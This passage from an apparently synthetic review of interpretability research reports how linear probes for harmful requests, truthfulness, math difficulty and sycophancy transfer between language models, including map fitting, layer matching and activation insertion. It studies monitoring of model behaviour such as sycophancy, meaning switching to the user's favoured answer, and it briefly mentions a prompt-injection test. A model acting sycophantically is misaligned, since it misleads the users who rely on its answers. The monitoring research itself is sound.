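| Hard or easy problem (MATH-500) | 0.771 | 0.684 | 0.780 |

On three of the tasks, the carried difference-of-means probe was nearly as good as the target model's own probe. The loss on truthfulness is larger than the table suggests, because a difference of means is not the best probe for it. In the first four models that Alpman and Altun studied, a probe that also accounted for covariance reached 0.93.

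The carried probes detect more than suspicious words. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful and harmless requests, two classifiers that used the text directly had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.95 for a carried probe. But carrying a probe only modestly reduces the need for labelled data. Alpman and Altun estimate that it replaces at most 4 labelled examples from the target model on XSTest, about 20 on hh-rlhf and TruthfulQA, and 57 on MATH-500. Anyone who still has the training texts can do as well or better by fitting a new probe.

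*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* independently checks this on three models, one each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. When a linear map fitted on neutral text carried truthfulness and sentiment probes from one model to another, the probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the target probe's AUC above chance.

Alpman and Altun also compared rotations with the relative representations of Bakker and Louizos, which combine all of a model's layers. With tuned probes, rotations had an AUC of 0.82 over the four tasks, and relative representations had 0.71. The comparison probably understates how well relative representations work, because Bakker and Louizos took their anchors from the same dataset as the task, not from unrelated sentences.

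### Why tuning on the source can hurt

Probes fitted for accuracy take account of how much activations vary within each class. The simplest version is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means and Σ is the within-class covariance. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives large weights to directions with little variance, where even a small difference between the classes stands out.

Adjusting for covariance helps on the source model but is risky on other models. Suppose the class means differ by 2 along a strong direction with variance 1, and by 0.2 along a weak direction with variance 0.01. The covariance-adjusted probe has weights of 2 and 20 and an AUC of 0.98, while the difference of means has weights of 2 and 0.2 and an AUC of 0.92. Now suppose the map to the target model carries the strong direction correctly but sends the weak one to a direction with the same variance and no information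 about the class. The adjusted probe's AUC falls to 0.84, while that of the difference of means stays at 0.92.

Alpman and Altun found that, in every pair and task, weak directions (those with less variance in the source) agreed less well with their counterparts in the target. When they moved gradually from the adjusted probe to the difference of means on their first 12 pairs, AUC after transfer rose on all four tasks. On TruthfulQA it rose from 0.60 to 0.82, while the same two probes fitted directly to the target scored 0.85 and 0.87.

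Poor estimates of the weak directions from small samples may explain only part of the failure. When Alpman and Altun fitted strongly adjusted probes to two halves of the same training data, the probes had a cosine of only 0.08 to 0.18. But more training data did not close the gap between tuned and difference-of-means probes on any of the four tasks, although they had predicted that it would. With one fixed, strongly adjusted probe for truthfulness, going from 30 to 300 examples raised the AUC of the target's own probe from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered that of the carried probe from 0.72 to 0.62. The extra data seem to have helped the probe find directions that predict truthfulness in the source model but not in others.

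The advantage of the difference of means averaged 0.054 over all four tasks, but it was clearly larger than the variation between models only on XSTest and MATH-500. On a test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text to hijack a model), the tuned probes transferred better, at 0.835 compared with 0.781.

### Closer maps, worse probes

Alpman and Altun found that maps that predicted the other model's activations more accurately carried probes less well. They compared rotations with more flexible maps, using up to 20,000 anchors to rule out a shortage of data as the explanation. In the table, fit is R² on held-out sentences, and AUC is for difference-of-means probes over the four tasks.

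| Map, fitted on 20,000 anchors | Fit to new sentences | AUC of carried probes |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation with one overall scale | 0.41 | 0.891 |
| Rotation plus a small neural network | 0.58 | 0.868 |
| Neural network alone | 0.64 | 0.849 |
| Ridge regression | 0.66 | 0.870 |
| Kernel ridge regression (nonlinear) | 0.66 | 0.875 |

With 600 anchors, Alpman and Altun found that whitening the activations before rotating them also improved the fit but lowered the AUC from 0.878 to 0.851.

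Their explanation is that flexible maps shrink some directions much more than others. Suppose two models share variation with variance 100 along one axis and 1 along a second, and each model adds its own unrelated variation with variance 7 along both. The best linear prediction of one model from the other multiplies the first axis by 100/107, or 0.93, and the second by 1/8, or 0.125. This lowers the mean squared error from 28, with no shrinking, to 21.4. But it also changes a probe's weights from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.56, 0.10), which rotates the probe by 43 degrees. If the labelled texts have class means that differ by (3, 4) and a variance of 4 within each class along both axes, the original probe has an AUC of 0.96 and the shrunken one 0.90.

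The measurements fit this account. In the SQuAD activations, the strongest quarter of directions held 97.3 percent of the variance, so a map can fit well while reproducing little of the rest. But the remaining directions held about 20 percent of the squared length of the target's own truthfulness probe and 40 percent of that of its mathematics probe. Ridge regression multiplied the strongest quarter of directions by 0.88 on average and the weakest quarter by 0.12. The cosine between the carried probe and the target's own was 0.43 with a rotation and 0.09 with ridge regression.

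That drop in cosine exaggerates the damage, since AUC fell by only 0.02. A probe can change a lot along directions where the labelled texts hardly vary without changing how it ranks them. On MATH-500, carried and native probes had a cosine of about 0.13, yet the carried probes kept about 95 percent of the native probes' AUC above chance. The signal-to-noise ratio on test data measures the damage better, and it fell less than the cosine did, from 2.17 to 1.96.

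Changing the anchors provides stronger evidence. Alpman and Altun used ridge regression to predict the source probe's score directly from the target's activations, which amounts to fitting a flexible map for a single direction. With SQuAD anchors, this scored 0.034 lower than a rotation. With unlabelled texts from the same domain as the task, the two methods tied at about 0.90. Shrinking therefore seems to hurt mainly when the anchors vary along different directions from the texts the probe classifies.

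### When the label belongs to the model

A request is harmful whichever model reads it, so in the four tasks above, every model has the same labels. Other labels depend on what each model does. Alpman and Altun tested probes for one such label, sycophancy, defined here as switching to the answer the user favours. For difference-of-means probes, the AUC fell from 0.78 with the target model's own probe to 0.71 with a transferred one. For logistic regression, it fell from 0.82 to 0.62.

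Models don't give in on the same prompts, so part of this drop would remain even with a perfect map. To separate the causes, Alpman and Altun scored each source probe in three ways:

- (a) on the source's activations, against the source's behaviour;
- (b) on the source's activations, against the target's behaviour;
- (c) on the target's activations after transfer, against the target's behaviour.

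The fall from (a) to (b) comes from label disagreement, because only the labels change. The fall from (b) to (c) comes from the probe's direction not carrying over to the other model. Sycophancy may also be easier to predict in one model than another, but this averages out because every model is a source as often as it is a target. The table gives averages over 12 pairs of models. Its last two rows use only prompts where the user's opinion went against both models' usual answers.

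| Prompts and probe | (a) | (b) | (c) | Share of loss from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, difference of means | 0.781 | 0.758 | 0.707 | 31% |
| All, logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.695 | 0.624 | 64% |
| Opposed, difference of means | 0.913 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 98% |
| Opposed, logistic regression | 0.907 | 0.715 | 0.527 | 51% |

On the opposed prompts, two models behaved alike only 70 percent of the time (Cohen's κ = 0.26). Label disagreement explains nearly all of the loss on these prompts for the difference of means, and about half for logistic regression. These shares are rough because the prompts cover only 32 claims. When all prompts are included, the label effect for the difference of means could be zero.

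The score in (c) could exceed the score in (b), because a carried probe that detected whether the target was about to give in could predict the target's behaviour better than the source's activations do. On the opposed prompts, the difference-of-means probe did no better, with 0.798 against 0.800. It may mostly measure how strongly a prompt invites agreement, which is a property of the input.

Some behavioural probes do transfer between models. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict, from the first 128 tokens of a solution, whether a model would solve a mathematics problem. Among four models, probes carried from one model to another had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for probes trained on the target model. On a fifth model, GPT-OSS-20B, the carried probe was close to chance at 0.52, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.79.

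In their TruthfulQA results, probes for the correct one of two answers worked well when trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself, but every probe carried to it from another model was near chance. Label disagreement cannot explain this failure, because the correct answer is the same for all models. Llama-3.2-3B was the least accurate of the six models on those questions, and carried probes generally did worse on less accurate target models.

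### Averaging probes from several models

Once several source probes are in the target's coordinates, one can average them:

w̄ = (1/K) Σ Rₖ(μ₁ₖ − μ₀ₖ).

Here K is the number of source models, and Rₖ maps source k's activations into the target's space. The average w̄ is the pooled probe from the toy example, fitted after alignment. If the rotated activations of all K sources are pooled, with the same number of examples per class from each source, the difference between the two class means is exactly w̄. Any offset specific to one source appears in both class means and cancels. Alpman and Altun also scaled each mapped probe to length 1 before averaging, so that models with large activations would not dominate.

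Averaging probes carried from several models helps if their errors differ. If four carried probes each have a cosine of 0.5 with the ideal direction and their errors are orthogonal to one another, their average has a cosine of 0.76 with that direction.

For each target, Alpman and Altun used only sources from other families, which meets the requirement of leaving out whole families. The table shows median AUC over the six targets. The pooled logistic regression is a single tuned probe fitted to the stacked, rotated activations of the same sources.

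| Task | One source | Average of sources | Pooled logistic regression | Target's own difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 0.979 | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| XSTest | 0.967 | 0.976 | 0.922 | 0.980 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.808 | 0.821 | 0.847 | 0.865 |
| MATH-500 | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.741 | 0.780 |

On the three tasks with room for improvement, averaging closed 38 to 46 percent of the gap to the target's own probe. This excludes targets where a single source already outperformed that probe. Adding a second model family helped more than adding a third. The gains are small, and on XSTest the uncertainty interval across models includes zero.

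Pooling also seems to offset some of the harm from tuning. The pooled logistic regression did better than the typical tuned probe from one source on every task, most clearly on TruthfulQA (0.847 compared with 0.799) and MATH-500 (0.741 compared with 0.684). A direction that predicts the label in only one source helps little on the others, so the pooled fit relies on it less.

### Which layers correspond

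Alpman and Altun matched layers by relative depth, and the depth they chose affected carried probes more than probes fitted on the target models. When they used the middle layers instead of those at 60 percent depth, AUC for truthfulness on the first 12 pairs fell from 0.82 to 0.67 for carried probes and from 0.87 to 0.81 for the targets' own.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, learned the correspondence between layers from data. Their map predicts each layer of one model from a weighted mixture of all the layers of the other, with weights computed separately for each prompt. They trained it on 42 ordered pairs of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Early layers mostly matched early layers and late ones matched late ones, but each layer drew on a band of several layers in the other model.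 Restricting the map to one source layer, or using the same weights for every prompt, made it worse.

For models of similar size, the mapped activations were closest to those of the right prompt 83 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent when the map paired layers by relative depth. The gains were largest between models from different families. Mixing layers may help only by averaging out noise, because neighbouring layers of a transformer add to the same residual stream and so share most of their content. The gains therefore don't establish that one layer's computation is spread over several layers in another model.

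The learned layer map improved probe transfer less than it improved matching. Sudakov and colleagues transferred probes that detect when a model answers a trivia question incorrectly. With the learned map, the probes' AUC was between 0.66 and 0.69, at most 0.04 higher than with layers paired by relative depth. As with Alpman and Altun's flexible maps, better reconstruction predicted probe transfer poorly. Models also get different questions wrong, so differences in their labels may partly explain the low scores.

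*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) fitted linear maps between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B at several depths and used the target model's output layer to generate text from the mapped activations. Only maps near the top of the network worked. Alpman and Altun's probes transferred from lower layers, possibly because a probe for harmful requests needs only one direction, whereas generating text requires enough information to choose each next word.

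### Small models

Transfer between small models of different families can be much weaker. In an informal experiment with Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, probes carried by a linear map recognised sports news with 71 percent accuracy and toxic text with 64 percent, but did no better than chance on sentiment. Between two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, accuracy on sports news was 97 percent. The experiment tested only one pair from different families, and its flexible maps may have lowered the scores.

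Model size can also affect transfer within a family. Bakker and Louizos carried a probe for correct answers to exam questions from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion, where it had an AUC of 0.948, close to the 0.960 of the larger model's own probe. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was near chance, but the smaller model's own probe reached only 0.68, so there was little signal for any probe to detect.

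### Inserting activations into another model

A harder test is whether one model can use another's activations in its own computation. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M and inserted the mapped activations into the larger model while it answered questions that require several reasoning steps. After scaling to length 1, the mapped activations had a cosine of 0.97 with the real ones and an R² of 0.88. The table shows how often the answer contained the right word or phrase.

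| Activations in the larger model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8.8% |
| Small amount of the mapped activations added | 9.3% |
| Replaced by the mapped activations | 0.3% |
| Replaced, after correcting their length | 0.8% |
| Replaced by mapped activations from other questions | 0.6% |
| Replaced by its own activations | 8.8% |

Adding a small amount of the mapped vectors to the activations produced a gain within the margin of error. Replacing the activations with the mapped vectors nearly eliminated correct answers, even after Zhang and Xin corrected the vectors' length, which had been about 80 times too small. Reinserting the model's own activations did no harm, so the insertion procedure did not cause the failure.

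The lack of improvement is weak evidence against transfer, because the smaller model may have had nothing useful to contribute; letting it pass on what it knew as text did not help either. The harm from replacement is stronger evidence. A cosine of 0.97 still leaves an error about a quarter as long as the activation vector. If most of that vector is the same for every question, as can happen in language models, the error may be as large as the part specific to the question.

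Alpman and Altun also tried writing rotated activations back into a model, but those preliminary experiments failed the criteria they had set in advance. A probe works as long as the map is roughly right along one direction, but the layers above an insertion use many directions at once, including weak ones that a map fits poorly.
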